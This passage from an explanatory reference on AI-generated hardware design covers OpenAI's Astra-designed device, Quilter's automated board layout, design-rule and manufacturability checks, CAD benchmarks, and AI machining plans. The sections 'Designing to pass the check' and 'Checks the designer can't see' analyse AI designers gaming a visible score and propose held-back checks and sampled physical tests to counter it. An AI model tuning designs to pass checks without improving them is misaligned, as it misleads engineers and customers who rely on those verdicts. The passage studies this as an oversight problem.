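OpenAI's *Accelerating engineering for the physical world*, published on 3 November 2026, uses this device as its first example of how the company's models help engineers "design, simulate, and build physical products". According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI用GPT-6 Astra从头设计硬件* (2026), a Chinese news article about the announcement, the hardware team wanted to test whether Astra could create a device without direct human edits. Two team members ran the test as a side project and had a design in under a week. A contract manufacturer, a firm that builds products to other companies' designs, then made a small batch of prototypes in less than a month.

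The device lets its user talk to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Astra worked out what functions the device needed and designed its appearance, borrowing from toys, games and a recent OpenAI collaboration with the keyboard maker Work Louder. It also designed the enclosure, the internal structure that holds the components in place, and the user interface. It chose the electronic components, laid out a circuit board to fit the space, and wrote the firmware (the software stored on the device) and the connection to Codex.

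Having one model do all this removes the handovers that McClelland compared to a game of telephone. If Astra picks a taller connector, it can raise the lid without waiting for a mechanical engineer. But if it has the connector's height wrong, the board and the enclosure will both contain the error and will still fit each other on screen.

The design was not ready for production. Astra did not consistently allow for tolerances, the details needed for assembly or the manufacturer's production limits, and 凤凰网 reports that the design still needs several rounds of review and revision. The article gives no examples of these faults, but a small plastic gadget can illustrate them.

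Production limits depend on the process. Factories usually mass-produce plastic enclosures by injecting molten plastic into a steel mould, and the walls need a slight taper so that the part slides out. A manufacturing engineer can spot a missing taper on the CAD model in minutes. If nobody notices until a toolmaker has cut the mould, the correction may take weeks.

Tolerance faults are harder to see because the CAD model shows every part at exactly its stated size. Suppose a board is 60.0 mm wide and its slot in the enclosure is 60.3 mm wide, each with a tolerance of ±0.2 mm. In the model, the board fits with 0.3 mm to spare. But the factory may deliver a 60.2 mm board and a 60.1 mm slot, both within tolerance, and they will jam. Most pairs will fit, so a small batch of prototypes may well contain none that jam.

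A CAD model also shows the parts in their final positions but not how they got there. A battery cable might just reach its socket when the case is closed, but be too short to plug in while the case is open. An assembler would discover this on the first unit, but would be unlikely to notice a missing taper if the prototype enclosures were 3D printed, because 3D printing doesn't need one.

凤凰网 does not say whether OpenAI's staff, the manufacturer's engineers reading the files, or the people assembling the prototypes found each fault. It also does not say how many rounds of review there were, how many hours they took, or whether any took place before the manufacturer built anything. The test therefore shows that review was necessary, but it can't be used to estimate how much work review takes or to compare one kind of reviewer with another.

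The condition that nobody edit the CAD model directly also means that a reviewer has to tell the designer what is wrong. When the designer is an AI system, this leaves a written record of the fault and the correction. OpenAI says the shortcomings helped it identify what future models need to do better, so one manufacturer's objections could affect many later designs. It is unclear whether the later revisions followed this condition, or how the lessons will reach a new model. A newer internal model scores well above Astra on a benchmark of rebuilding parts and reading board connections, but a model could do both well and still draw a cable that is too short.

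The same hardware and infrastructure teams use Codex and ChatGPT to create and alter CAD models, prepare manufacturing drawings, set up simulations and review designs. Their token use (tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) has grown 23-fold since February 2026. Some of that growth may come from extra checking, since reviewing a design also uses tokens. But if one model draws a part and a related model reviews it, the two may share blind spots, as OpenAI's code generator and code reviewer may.

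### Project Speedrun

Quilter's project covered a narrower part of the work and came with more figures. The lead engineer, Ben Jordan, began with the i.MX 8M Mini evaluation platform, a working computer that the chipmaker NXP supplies as a starting point for its customers' products. According to Quilter's *Project 27*, which describes the same computer under another name, Jordan prepared the design and constraints for both boards and submitted the jobs. Constraints give layout software requirements that aren't in the schematic, such as how wide a power trace must be or which traces must match in length.

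The smaller board, called a system-on-module, holds the processor, memory and storage. It plugs into a baseboard that, according to VentureBeat, provides Ethernet, USB, HDMI and audio connections. Together the boards have 843 components with 5,141 pins, on eight layers of copper. Quilter's software ran several attempts in parallel, each with a different starting point and somewhat different constraints. In 27 hours it placed the components, routed the traces, ran its physics checks and returned a ranked set of candidates.

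Quilter says the routing was 98% complete. The engineer then adjusted the broad areas of copper that distribute power, rearranged clusters of vias and swapped a few footprints, the patterns of pads that components attach to. The engineer didn't have to remove any of the existing routing. A few connectors were out of stock and the team dropped a Wi-Fi module, but the company says neither caused a delay.

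Quilter compares the hours spent on this clean-up with quotes from professional board designers for laying out the same boards by hand. The trade magazine PCD&F gives the quote for each board. Quilter says the clean-up took 38.5 hours, 12 of them on the baseboard, which leaves 26.5 for the system-on-module.

| Board | Clean-up after Quilter (hours) | Quote for manual layout (hours) | Quote divided by clean-up |
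|---|---|---|---|
| Baseboard | 12 | 238 | 20 |
| System-on-module | 26.5 | 190 | 7 |
| Both | 38.5 | 428 | 11 |

The module had a lower quote than the baseboard but needed more than twice as much clean-up. It is denser, with traces and gaps as narrow as 2 mil (thousandths of an inch), or 0.05 mm, compared with 3.5 mil on the baseboard. The software may therefore save the most time on long but routine boards and leave the difficult ones to people. If so, an average such as 38.5 hours is a poor guide to review time for a company whose boards are all dense.

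The 11-fold saving compares the actual hours with an estimate for manual layout, because nobody laid out the boards by hand for comparison. *Project 27* calls the 38.5 hours "human input", but Quilter elsewhere describes all of them as clean-up, so they apparently exclude the time Jordan spent preparing the design and constraints. A manual job needs preparation too, but probably less, because an experienced designer already knows many conventions that have to be written down for software.

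*Project 27* also says that a single engineer designed and verified a working computer in less than a week. That can only be true of the layout, because the manufacturer, Sierra Circuits, took three days to fabricate the baseboard and three more to assemble it, and the module took longer. Six days is still a short wait for physical evidence. Quilter says it paid standard commercial rates and received no special treatment.

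### Checking a board against the fabricator's rules

Software can check much of a circuit board before anyone makes it, because many of a fabricator's requirements are simple measurements. The fabricator publishes its limits, including the narrowest trace it can etch, the smallest gap it can leave and the smallest hole it can drill. An engineer enters these limits in the layout program. A design-rule check (DRC) then measures the traces, pads, holes and gaps, and lists every one that breaks a limit. Fabricators commonly run a similar check on the files they receive, since a customer may have used another shop's limits.

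One such rule concerns vias. The fabricator drills a via through a round copper pad, and the copper left around the hole is called the annular ring. A 0.20 mm hole centred in a 0.45 mm pad leaves a ring 0.125 mm wide. If the drill drifts 0.075 mm off centre, the narrowest side of the ring is still 0.05 mm. With a 0.30 mm pad, the ring is only 0.05 mm wide, so the same drift takes the hole over the edge of the pad and may weaken the connection. The fabricator works this out once and publishes a minimum ring width. Like McClelland's washer clearance, the rule then applies a workshop's knowledge of its own machines to every hole on every board, with very little effort.

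The result depends on which shop's rules the engineer entered. Sierra made the baseboard, which has 3.5 mil traces and gaps, on a standard schedule, but had to make the 2 mil module on its high-density line. A layout that passes the rules for that line would fail at a shop that can't etch traces narrower than 5 mil. OpenAI's contract manufacturer may have had the same problem if Astra designed for a generic capable factory rather than the one that had the job.

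A companion check compares the copper with the schematic and lists any missing or accidental connections. An engineer can use it to find the unrouted 2% of a large board without inspecting all 5,141 pins. Neither check can find a mistake in the schematic. If the schematic wrongly joins one chip's transmit pin to another chip's transmit pin, a layout that matches it passes both checks, and the chips cannot communicate. A footprint for the wrong version of a component also passes if its pads have legal sizes and gaps, and the assembler then finds that the component doesn't fit.

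Engineers can also write rules for some kinds of electrical behaviour. Signals travel about 150 mm along a board's traces in a nanosecond. On a memory bus that carries three billion bits a second on each wire, a bit lasts about 0.33 nanoseconds. A trace 10 mm longer than its neighbour delivers its bit about 0.07 nanoseconds late, a fifth of the time available. An engineer can set a maximum difference in length, and the DRC will flag any trace that exceeds it. If the engineer forgets to set the limit, or groups the wrong traces together, the DRC will report no problem.

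That makes Jordan's preparation an important part of overseeing this design. A second engineer might prevent more faults by spending an hour reading the constraints than by spending it looking at finished traces, because an error in a constraint affects every candidate the software produces. The vibration requirement for EXCITE's bracket had the same weakness.

Engineers also have to decide what to do about the violations a check reports. Many are harmless, such as a deliberate overlap between the pads of a special connector, and the engineer marks them as acceptable. A long list of harmless violations makes it easier to accept a serious one by mistake. At a hundred boards a day, running the DRC would take little computing time, but somebody would still have to read the lists of violations.

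### What a successful boot proves

Both boards worked without revision. Quilter reports that they powered on immediately, set up their memory and ran full workloads. Debian, a version of Linux, started on the first attempt, and according to PCD&F the computer could handle video calls and games.

Jordan tested the boards in an order that made faults easier to locate. Before the new module arrived, the team checked the baseboard with an NXP module that was known to work. If the computer had then failed with the new module, that module would have been the most likely cause. If both boards had been untested, a blank screen could have come from any of the 843 components.

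Starting Linux is a demanding test that provides a lot of evidence for a few days' wait and the price of a prototype. The power circuits have to deliver several voltages, the processor has to read its first instructions from storage, and the memory has to work at high speed while the operating system loads. A short circuit in the power supply or any of many faults in the memory wiring would stop the boot. The boot also tests the combined effect of thousands of connections, including interactions that nobody wrote a rule for. A video call then tests the network, sound and display.

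The layout software's share of the success is less clear. PCD&F reports that board projects typically allow for as many as three to five respins, each a revised layout followed by another round of fabrication. Many respins correct mistakes in the circuit, but Jordan's circuit came from a platform that NXP had already made to work. The changes appear modest, such as doubling the storage from 16 to 32 gigabytes. Isolating the software's contribution would require knowing how often human layouts of the same circuit work the first time.

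A board that boots perfectly can also fail as a product, for instance because its traces act as antennas and disturb nearby radios. US rules for home equipment limit emissions between 30 and 88 MHz to 100 microvolts per metre, measured three metres away. A computer that exceeds the limit can run normally, so engineers test for emissions with an antenna, usually in a shielded chamber. A common cause of excess emissions is a signal trace that crosses a gap in the copper beneath it, which forces the returning current to take a wider loop. Engineers also apply static shocks to a product, which matters particularly for a device that people handle all day, like OpenAI's.

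Heat takes time to build up, and many processors slow down when they get hot, so a computer with inadequate cooling may start normally and become sluggish an hour later. A chip's temperature also rises about as much as that of its surroundings, so a chip that settles at 70 °C on a desk in a 20 °C room would reach roughly 100 °C in 50 °C air. *Project 27* points out that computers of this kind often go into car infotainment systems, where it gets much hotter than on a desk. To test the cooling, a technician has to run the heaviest expected workload in the hottest expected conditions until the temperature stops rising.

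Long-term reliability takes longest to test. Components and circuit boards expand by different amounts as they warm, which flexes the solder joints a little each time. Engineers speed up the test by repeatedly heating and cooling boards in a chamber. At an hour per cycle, 1,000 cycles take six weeks, which is far longer than Quilter's whole layout project.

In the accounts described here, neither company has published results of this kind for its device, and both have an interest in the outcome. 凤凰网 relays OpenAI's statements, and the trade press repeats Quilter's figures. OpenAI's admission that Astra neglected tolerances and assembly is believable because it reflects poorly on the model, although a company with a stronger model in reserve loses little by making it. Quilter has made an independent check easier by offering the cleaned-up design files for download. An outside engineer could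 order the boards from Sierra and run emissions and temperature tests on them. The original layout would be just as useful to study, because comparing the two versions would show exactly what the engineer changed during the clean-up.

### How many reviewers a layout tool needs

Quilter's figures allow a rough estimate of how much human work a fast design tool creates. If the software takes c hours to compute each design, one installation running all year produces 8,760/c designs. If a person then spends h hours on each design, and each reviewer works 1,800 hours a year, the installation needs (8,760/c) × h/1,800 reviewers.

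At 27 hours of computing each, the software would lay out about 324 computers like Speedrun in a year. At 38.5 hours each, these designs would need about 12,500 hours of human work, or seven people. Laying them out by hand at 428 hours each would take 77 people, so the tool would save a great deal of labour even if every design got the full clean-up.

| Scenario | Computing per design (hours) | Review per design (hours) | Designs per year | Reviewers needed |
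|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quilter's figures | 27 | 38.5 | 324 | 6.9 |
| Review time halves | 27 | 19.25 | 324 | 3.5 |
| Computing time falls tenfold | 2.7 | 38.5 | 3,244 | 69.4 |
| Both changes | 2.7 | 19.25 | 3,244 | 34.7 |

If review takes half as long, the company needs four reviewers, rounded up. If computing time falls tenfold instead, it needs 70. If it kept its original seven, they would have less than four hours for each design, about a tenth of what Speedrun received. Renting ten times as many computers would have the same effect as faster software. Unless a company limits how many designs it starts, the number of reviewers will determine how many it can finish properly.

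Seven is also a low estimate for 324 designs. The team would be busy 99% of the time, so one long illness or a run of dense boards would create a backlog. The estimate excludes respins, conversations with the manufacturer and the tests that follow a successful boot. A 1,000-hour temperature test on each design would alone keep 37 chambers running all year, or fewer if designs shared chambers.

The bigger uncertainty is whether 38.5 hours of clean-up amounts to 38.5 hours of review. An engineer finishing a power area looks closely at that area, but may never examine a trace elsewhere that the software completed without trouble. Clean-up time will probably fall as the software becomes able to finish these areas itself. The time an engineer needs to understand a finished board may not fall, and could rise, because clean-up is one of the ways engineers get to know the layout. A manager who counted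 only clean-up hours might conclude, as they approached zero, that the boards no longer needed a reviewer.

A company could also use the extra speed to generate more candidate layouts for each product and have an engineer review only the one the software ranks highest. It would then not need more reviewers as the software got faster. But the top-ranked layout could still perform badly on something nobody had entered as a constraint.

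## Automated manufacturability checks on AI-generated parts

A circuit-board fabricator can publish most of its limits as minimum widths and gaps, but a machine shop's limits are harder to list because they depend on the cutter's length, its holder, the clamp and how much metal the machinist has already removed. Software can still check many of them from a CAD model in seconds. These automated checks are the cheapest and earliest form of manufacturability review, and probably the only one fast enough to cover every part an AI agent designs.

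### How software judges whether a shop can machine a part

A milling cutter spins, so it leaves a rounded corner wherever two walls meet inside a pocket. The corner's radius can't be smaller than the cutter's. If a pocket is 40 mm deep and its internal corners have a radius of 1.5 mm, the cutter that finishes them can be no wider than 3 mm, so it has to reach about 13 times its diameter. A cutter bends roughly like a rod held at one end, and for a given length and sideways force, its deflection is inversely proportional to the fourth power of its diameter. The 3 mm cutter therefore bends about 120 times as far as a 10 mm cutter. It may chatter, leave a sloping wall or snap unless the machinist takes very light cuts. If the designer increases the corner radius to 5 mm, a 10 mm cutter can finish the corners at a reach of four times its diameter, which is routine. Software can flag the problem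 simply by dividing the pocket's depth by twice its corner radius and comparing the result with a limit.

Tool access takes more calculation, because the holder that grips the cutter also has to stay clear of the part. *MillBill* (2026) points out that a deep, narrow region can be visible from above and still be out of reach. The software can store the part as a height map, a grid of surface heights seen from the cutter's direction. At each position, the tip of a flat-ended cutter can't go lower than the highest surface within the cutter's radius. It also can't go lower than the highest surface within the holder's radius, minus the length by which the cutter sticks out. For example, if a pocket is 20 mm wide and 40 mm deep, the holder is 30 mm wide and the cutter sticks out 25 mm, the holder hits the top of the part with the bottom 15 mm of the pocket still uncut. *MillBill* screens a library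 of cutters this way.

Thin walls bend away from the cutter, so most checks set a minimum thickness. But a wall drawn at 1.1 mm beside a hole can end up at 0.95 mm, below a 1 mm limit, if the tolerances allow the hole to be 0.1 mm too wide and 0.1 mm out of position. Software that reads only the CAD model will miss this, because the tolerances are usually on the drawing.

Workholding is even harder to check. A vice needs two firm, roughly parallel faces, which must remain intact until the last cut. According to *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* (2026), a program needs the machine's travel limits, the position of the raw metal and every fixture, and the cutter's radius and length before it can plan safe cutter movements. A CAD model of the finished part contains none of these. A check can look for suitable faces, but it can't confirm that a particular shop can hold the part.

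Online quoting services, such as those NASA's engineers used for their brackets, run checks like these when a customer uploads a model, and typically return a price and warnings about difficult features. The company loses money if its software quotes a price for a part it can't make, so it has good reason to catch features its machines can't cut. It has much less reason to check whether the part is strong enough, and it normally doesn't ask the customer what loads the part will carry.

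### A check that learns the rules

In *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks-Based Tolerance-Aware Manufacturability Assessment Integrating Design-for-Manufacturing Principles* (January 2026), Deylami, Izadipour and Alaeddini trained a neural network to assess manufacturability. They generated 300,000 synthetic designs, 100,000 for each of three cases: a rectangular block with a drilled hole, a block with a milled pocket, and a block with both. For the drilled block, the network takes 15 numbers as input: the block's three dimensions, the hole's diameter, depth and two position coordinates, and an upper and lower tolerance for each of those four hole values. The inputs do not include a CAD model or any loads.

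The method rests on a theorem by Kolmogorov and Arnold. Any continuous function of several variables on a bounded region can be written using only addition and functions of one variable:

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_q φ_q(Σ_p ψ_{p,q}(x_p))

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network passes each input through a learned curve and adds the results, whereas an ordinary neural network multiplies each input by a learned weight. The output is a score between 0 and 1, and a part passes at 0.5 or above. An engineer can plot the curves and, with further analysis, find which dimension lowered a part's score the most.

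On designs kept out of training, the network was right 97.6% of the time for holes, 95.8% for pockets and 89.6% for the combination. The best of the 14 other methods was right about 83% of the time on the combination. Passing a design that can't be made is the error that matters most for oversight. The network did this for 3% of the unmakeable holes, 4% of the pockets and 14% of the combinations, where the number of ways to fail had risen from 20 to 252.

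These figures measure how often the network agrees with a script that used textbook rules and a list of commercially available tools to label each design as makeable or not. The network learned to imitate the script, but anyone with the script could run it directly and get every label right. A learned check would be more useful if its labels came from a shop's records of scrapped parts, since machinists may know things that nobody has turned into a rule.

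Deylami and colleagues also used the network to repair a deliberately bad block. At each step they looked at which dimension was lowering the score, changed the design and ran the check again.

| Version | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Sharp pocket corners, 1 mm wall, 5 mm hole 30 mm deep | 0.004 |
| 1 | Pocket corners rounded to 2.5 mm | 0.022 |
| 2 | Pocket corners rounded to 5 mm | 0.132 |
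| 3 | Pocket moved, so the wall grows to 7 mm | 0.130 |
| 4 | Hole shortened to 20 mm | 0.769 |

They then machined two of the versions. Version 2, which still had the 1 mm wall, came out badly distorted, and version 4 came out well. This is physical evidence, though from only two parts, that the check can find a real fault before machining.

The scores are a poor guide to progress, though. Thickening the wall fixed the fault that ruined the machined part but slightly lowered the score, so a program that kept only changes that raised the score would have rejected the fix. Version 3 also scored about the same as version 2, even though, according to the paper, drilling version 3's deep hole is technically possible. The check also had no way to flag shortening the hole as a problem, so if a bolt needed all 30 mm, the final block would be easy to make but useless.

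### Where designs drop out

Benchmarks for AI-generated CAD increasingly apply several checks to each design, which gives more detail than a single score. *MUSE* (Dong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 models one attempt at each of 106 designs, including chairs, tables and business card holders, many of which have several parts. GPT-6 Astra did best by a wide margin. Its code ran and exported a CAD model for 99% of the designs, and for 90% the solids were also closed, did not cut through themselves and did not overlap.

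Software then compared the parts and joints with a reference design, using scores that penalise both missing and extra items. Astra scored 90% for having the right parts, 86% for connecting the right ones and 74% for using the right type of joint. Finally, a vision-language model evaluated drawings of each design and rated 87% as having the structures needed for their use and 85% as mechanically sound.

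Only 61 of Astra's 106 designs (58%) passed every check. GPT-5.5 came next with 35%. Astra did worst on joints, and even a joint of the right type may not fit. In the Astra joints where the software could measure clearance, the clearance was off by 0.33 mm on average. A peg that should have 0.2 mm of room will jam if it is 0.33 mm too wide.

Singh and colleagues apply a different series of checks in CADEngBench, and the scores come from the older models described earlier.

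| Check | What a design must do | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Valid solid | Run, produce a solid, and survive export and re-import | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 58% |
| Requirements | Also meet the stated dimensions, features and machining rules | Gemini 3 Flash, 30% |
| Parameter change | Change the right feature, and nothing else, when one dimension changes | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 41% |
| Editing | Make a requested change to a supplied part without damaging the rest | Gemini 3 Flash, 72% |
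| Simulation | Match a reference part's stress and deflection in FEA | Gemini 3 Flash, 46% of comparisons |

The machining rules require walls at least 1 mm thick, holes at least 2 mm wide, and hole depths of no more than eight times the diameter. The 40 mm pocket with tight corners breaks none of them. They would also allow the 5 mm hole that Deylami and colleagues shortened, since its 30 mm depth is only six times its diameter, and a 1 mm wall like the one that came out distorted. A pass therefore means little unless the reader knows which rules the software applied. Singh and colleagues say that these are general screens and do not certify that a shop can make the part.

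The editing results matter once a check finds a fault, because the model then has to change the part without breaking something else. When the edit was to a separate body that could be changed independently, 247 of 248 attempts succeeded. When the part's history involved joined bodies, cuts or several bodies, the success rate was between 40% and 46%. An automated check that sends designs back for repair would have to rerun every test, including those the part had already passed.

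The solver failed in only five of about 1,800 simulation attempts. Another 573 attempts failed earlier, when the software couldn't divide the part into elements or find where to apply the load. A further 554 ran normally, but the result exceeded an engineering limit or disagreed with the reference. Models that got more parts as far as simulation were no better at matching the reference (the rank correlation was 0.024). With only eight models, this is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that a model good at producing valid geometry will also produce parts that behave correctly under load.

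### High scores for similar shapes

Other benchmarks mainly measure how closely a shape matches a reference. *BenchCAD* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) contains 17,900 CAD programs from 106 families of industrial parts, such as gears, springs and flanges. In May, models often got the outline right but missed small features or chose the wrong operation, so their parts looked right but were inaccurate when measured. The main score is intersection over union (IoU), the volume that two shapes share divided by the volume they cover together. *CADMAGEDDON* (Pavlov, Gavrilov et al., 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.28 from images. By October, Anthropic was reporting 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 0.96 when the model could run Python to measure and revise its work.

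A part can have an IoU above 0.96 and still have missing or undersized holes, as the motor plate from the start of this reference shows. Without its holes, the plate has a volume of 60,000 mm³, and the six 5.5 mm holes remove only about 570 mm³. A plate with no holes therefore scores 0.99, and a plate with the 5 mm holes that caused the assembler so much trouble scores 0.998.

BenchCAD 2.0, which Chen and colleagues date to 12 October, is harder. It adds dimensioned engineering drawings and assemblies, and models must also rebuild parts from rendered views. For single parts, a fifth of the score depends on having the right number of bodies, through-holes and cavities. This check would catch a plate with no holes, but not one with holes half a millimetre too small. In rebuilding a part from four views, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 lead with 0.59, and GPT-6 Astra scores 0.58.

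Models also still struggle with real requests. *RealCADBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used descriptions, drawings and product photographs from factory automation. Between 57% and 81% of the programs from six frontier models ran, but their IoU was only 0.28 to 0.54. *CAD-bench* tests function more directly. Its 17 tasks include threaded parts that have to mate and gear trains that have to turn in a simulation, so a gear with the right outline and the wrong teeth should fail.

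### A bracket with half its load

None of these checks shows whether an engineer asked for the right part. Suppose a bracket has to carry 1,000 newtons, but someone enters 500. The optimiser removes metal until the calculated stress is 190 megapascals. The aluminium yields at about 240 megapascals and breaks a little above 300, so the bracket passes even with NASA's safety factors. In use, the load is twice as large, so the calculated stress rises to 380 megapascals and the bracket breaks.

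The geometry of a bracket designed for half its actual load doesn't reveal the mistake. When a strut of fixed width bends under a given load, its stress is inversely proportional to the square of its thickness, so carrying twice the load takes a strut about 1.4 times as thick. The faulty bracket might therefore have 5 mm struts instead of 7 mm ones. A shop can machine either version, and both have acceptable corners, walls and holes. Better optimisation can make the mistake more dangerous, because a less optimised design might have had enough spare metal to survive.

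More simulation doesn't help if it uses the same load. CADEngBench's simulations use assigned loads because the source models came without verified operating conditions. They show whether a generated part behaves like the reference under those loads, which may be quite different from the loads in service. Dong and colleagues likewise warn that their results do not establish load-bearing capacity, and nobody has built their reference designs.

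A physical test can fail in the same way. If a technician reads 500 newtons from the design file and hangs that weight on the bracket, the bracket passes. The test reveals the error only if the load comes from another source, such as the actual motor or a measurement on the machine. An engineer who knows that the motor weighs 100 kg could catch the error just by reading the number.

### Designing to pass the check

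Many systems now run the check while the part is being designed rather than afterward. In *Foundation Models for Automatic CAD Generation*, a model proposes a part, receives its scores and a list of problems, and tries again up to three times. The program keeps the version with the highest score. This can remove real faults, but it also rewards any change that raises the score, whether or not the part gets better.

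One component of that paper's score measures how much of its surrounding rectangle a part fills when viewed from above, so a plate with a large opening in the middle scores lower on it than a solid sheet, even if the design calls for the opening. Other components count the holes, and the instructions tell the model to preserve them, so closing the opening would probably not raise the overall score. But these safeguards cover only the features someone thought to protect. The instructions also tell the model to add rounded edges if there are none, even if the customer wanted square ones.

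Repeated attempts also make wrong passes more likely. In the combined case, the Kolmogorov–Arnold network passed 14% of unmakeable designs. If a designer submits n different unmakeable versions to a check with that error rate, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.86ⁿ, or 53% after five versions and 78% after ten. Real errors won't be independent, since similar designs tend to get similar scores. But a designer that can see the score can use it to guide its changes, and may find a weakness sooner than by guessing at random.

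A better check inside the loop still helps. *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (Son, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives its agents simulation results to work with, and stress is much closer to what an engineer cares about than the outline of a part. But an agent that receives feedback at 500 newtons will get better at designing parts for that load, not necessarily for others.

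### Checks the designer can't see

One defence is to let the designer use one set of checks and hold back a separate set to decide whether to accept the result. If a held-back check also misses 14% of unmakeable designs, and its errors are independent of the visible check's, then a designer with ten attempts at the visible check will get an unmakeable part past both only about 11% of the time. This rate would be higher if the checks shared errors. For example, two programs that both ignore tool holders will pass the same unreachable pocket.

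CADEngBench hides measurements of features that an edit should leave alone, and Chen and colleagues keep their reference parts in a separate computing environment. BenchCAD 2.0 keeps 28 cases private for the task of rebuilding parts from views. *CADMAGEDDON* reports 0.933 on the 23 public cases, compared with the leaders' 0.59, but the comparison is uneven because its agent received a full 3D mesh of each part instead of four pictures. Pavlov and colleagues also report the best of up to five attempts per part, selected using the benchmark's own score. A factory couldn't select attempts this way because it would have no reference part to compare them with.

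Another approach is to change the test every time. Engineering Bench's *CAD track · public leaderboard* generates new dimensions and loads for each run, and its operator claims that this stops the answers from leaking into training data. The company sells grading services, so it has an interest in saying so, but the method is sensible because it makes answers harder to memorise. It still doesn't test how a part handles kinds of load that the generator never produces.

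A held-back check also becomes less useful each time someone tells the designer why a part failed, because the designer can then adjust to that check as well. A company may want to give that feedback anyway, because later designs won't improve without it. It then needs to keep adding new checks, or to report the results of some checks only as an overall failure rate.

Physical tests suit that last role well. A shop can't afford to machine and load-test every design, but it can test a random sample of those the software has passed. If 5% of them are bad, a sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one. Customers could still receive bad parts that weren't sampled, but the sample's failure rate gives an estimate of how many faulty designs the software is passing. If that rate rises, the shop has a reason to distrust the software's verdicts before more parts reach customers.

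### What reviewers do with the time they save

Supporters of automated checks can fairly reply that the checks were never meant to catch loads that are half the correct size. A manufacturing engineer who spends the morning measuring corner radii has less attention left for how a technician will use a bracket or whether the load looks plausible. Software measures corners faster, and its accuracy doesn't drop with repetition. Deylami and colleagues cite research in which novice designers struggled to judge manufacturability, so a check that runs before the reviewer sees a part should remove many basic mistakes.

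Automated checks save less of the reviewer's time than they first appear to. If software sends back 58 of a hundred parts and the model repairs them, the reviewer still receives a hundred parts, and saves only the time it would have taken to find and explain the geometric faults. The amount saved depends on how reviewers spend their time now, which the benchmarks don't measure.

There is also little independent evidence that reviewers would spend the saved time on harder questions. Some developers at OpenAI began to treat an AI reviewer's approval as verification, which suggests that some reviewers would check less. A fairly cheap experiment could help settle this. Two groups of manufacturing engineers would review the same parts, some of them planted with a wrong load or a missing function, and only one group would see a report from an automated check. The reply would have good support if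 the group with the report found more of the planted faults in the same time. If it found fewer, the report would be giving false reassurance.

The wording of the report could affect the engineer's review. "Manufacturable" beside a green tick encourages the reader to stop checking. The report could instead list the rules the software applied, state that it did not check strength, and show the entered load with the name of whoever supplied it. An engineer who sees "500 N, from the customer's email" would at least know whom to ask about the load.

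## Whether AI can stand in for the machinist

Automated checks compare a part's geometry with a list of rules. A machinist has to plan how to make the part, and while planning often notices problems that no rule covers. If a language model could do the same planning from the drawing, a company could get a machinist's objections to every AI-generated design before anyone cut metal.

### What a machinist works out from a drawing

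Suppose a drawing shows a brass pin 5 mm in diameter and 50 mm long, with a small hole across it near one end. The machinist will shape it on a lathe, which spins the metal against a cutting tool. The machinist first chooses the stock, or raw bar, which needs extra length for the chuck (the rotating clamp) to grip and for parting off, the final cut that separates the pin. How the part is held and the order of operations depend on each other. The pin will probably move to a milling machine for the cross-hole, where the clamp mustn't cover the spot the drill has to reach. Each new setup also needs an accurate surface to measure from, which raw bar doesn't have.

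The pin's rigidity also matters. A round bar held at one end and pushed sideways at the other bends by FL³/(3EI), where F is the force, L the length that sticks out, E the stiffness of the metal and I = πd⁴/64 for a diameter d. For this pin, with E at about 100 gigapascals, a cutting force of 20 newtons moves the free end by 0.27 mm. The bar bends away from the tool, so the diameter there comes out about half a millimetre too large. With only 15 mm sticking out, the same force moves the end by 0.007 mm. A slender bar can also vibrate against the tool, which machinists call chatter, and the vibration ruins the surface.

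The machinist also checks whether the dimensions make sense. A pin with a shoulder and a retaining-ring groove probably carries a bearing. A tolerance of ±0.2 mm on its diameter would look odd, because the bearing might rattle or not go on at all.

Most problems the machinist finds this way are production difficulties, which the shop can overcome while still delivering exactly the part in the drawing, rather than design faults, which require a change to the drawing.

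| What the machinist considers | Production difficulty | Possible design fault |
|---|---|---|
| Stock | The bar in the storeroom is too short | The part is slightly wider than a standard bar, for no apparent reason |
| Workholding | The clamp covers a hole, so the job needs another setup | Any clamp would damage a surface that the drawing protects |
| Order of operations | One cut has to wait until another is finished | Whichever of two features comes first, the other becomes unreachable |
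| Rigidity and vibration | A thin pin needs support or an unusual cut | A wall bends too far under any practical cut to meet its tolerance |
| Dimensions | A tight tolerance makes the work slow | The dimensions don't add up, or a fit looks wrong for a standard bearing |

The first four rows mostly concern whether a shop can make the part at a sensible cost. Only the last row has much to do with whether the part will work, and it depends on the machinist recognising what the part is for. A planner that is good at overcoming production difficulties may therefore be a poor source of warnings about the design.

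### Karvonen's brass part

*Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks* (Karvonen, April 2025) described a test that every leading model since GPT-4 had failed. Karvonen, an AI researcher who had also machined prototype rocket-engine parts, asked each model for a detailed plan to make a small brass part with a three-axis mill and a two-axis lathe. Most machinists in a prototype shop would consider the job routine.

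Most of the models couldn't describe the part accurately. Claude 3.7, GPT-4.5 and o1-pro missed holes and the flats cut into its round surface, or described holes along its length that weren't there. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified most of the major features in about a quarter of its attempts, but it always missed the corner radius on the flats, which a machinist needs to know to choose a cutter.

Better vision exposed a second set of errors. The part was more than ten times as long as it was wide, and Gemini ignored the risk of bending and chatter. When Karvonen asked about chatter, it suggested a tailstock, a support that presses on the free end of the bar. This is the textbook answer, but the pressure can bow a thin, soft brass part. Gemini also proposed clamping one end in a block, machining some features, then turning the block 90 degrees to drill the cross-hole, but the hole was in the end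 that the block was still gripping.

Karvonen's own solution contradicts the textbook. For a part 3/16 inch in diameter, a machinist might start with a 3/4-inch bar and cut to the final diameter in one deep pass instead of many light ones. During that pass, the metal between the tool and the chuck is still four times as wide as the finished part, which makes it 256 times as stiff by the formula above. Machinists usually learn such tricks from a mentor. Karvonen blames the models' failures mainly on missing data, because nobody writes this knowledge down.

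This test used one part and one judge, and the models are now old. In informal reruns, newer models, up to Claude Fable 5, identified more of the part's features but showed little or no progress in spatial reasoning.

### Amodo's two lathe parts

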